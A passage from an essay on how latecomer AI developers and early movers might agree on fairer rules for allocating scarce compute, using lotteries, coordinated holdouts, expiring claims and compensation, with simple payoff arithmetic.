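But the operator may itself be an early mover. Several of the largest cloud companies also develop AI models and compete with their customers for chips. Such a company could announce a lottery for customers and exempt its own projects, so outsiders would need to see both the log of draws and a list of the blocks that never entered one.

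### Latecomers that change the rule together

Where no such body exists, latecomers can start by adopting a fairer rule among themselves. Two latecomers that reach a free block at the same time can draw lots for it without asking an incumbent, much as players of the losing colour in the Sydney experiment treated each other as equals.

Extending the rule to an early mover requires a latecomer to deviate deliberately, by refusing to yield unless the holder agrees to a nightly lottery. While the dispute lasts, each side gets −1 a night. The latecomer would get 0 by yielding, so it loses 1 a night by holding out. The holder would get 1 by accepting the lottery, so it loses 2 a night. Either side would gain 1 on every later night by winning, so in a dispute between just these two, the holder has more reason to give in.

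However, if a large holder gives up a block to one latecomer, fifty others may make the same demand, so it may be better off fighting the first one hard. The latecomers can respond by making their demands on the same day, which forces the holder to fight all of them at once. Companies that organise this would need legal advice, since competition law in many countries restricts agreements among rivals to act against another company.

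### What early movers might accept

Taking turns would move 10 of A's 20 to B. The latecomers can't buy A's consent, because they would have to pay A everything they gained. So where first possession works without waste, early movers have no reason to agree to a different rule.

Early movers have a reason to accept a fairer rule if first possession might collapse. Suppose A thinks latecomers will stop respecting possession with probability r, in which case both sides fight as if they had no rule and A earns only 5 over the ten nights. A then expects 20 − 15r from insisting on first possession. It should accept turns, which give it 10, if r is above two thirds, and the five-night expiry, which gives it 15, if r is above one third. Compensating latecomers with 5 would also leave A with 15, so the same one-third threshold applies. An early mover is therefore likely to offer leases or compensation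 well before it offers equal turns.

A developer that expects to lose its lead should also be more willing to compromise, because if claims expire, so will those of whoever overtakes it. Auctions may instead appeal to early movers as a way to keep their advantage, since they usually have the most money to bid.

The easiest concession for early movers is to share what nobody holds yet. A company that holds half of the world's large data centres could keep them all and agree to give everyone an equal chance at new sites. Its share would shrink as the world built more. This works only while supply grows quickly, and the supply of geostationary orbital slots did not.
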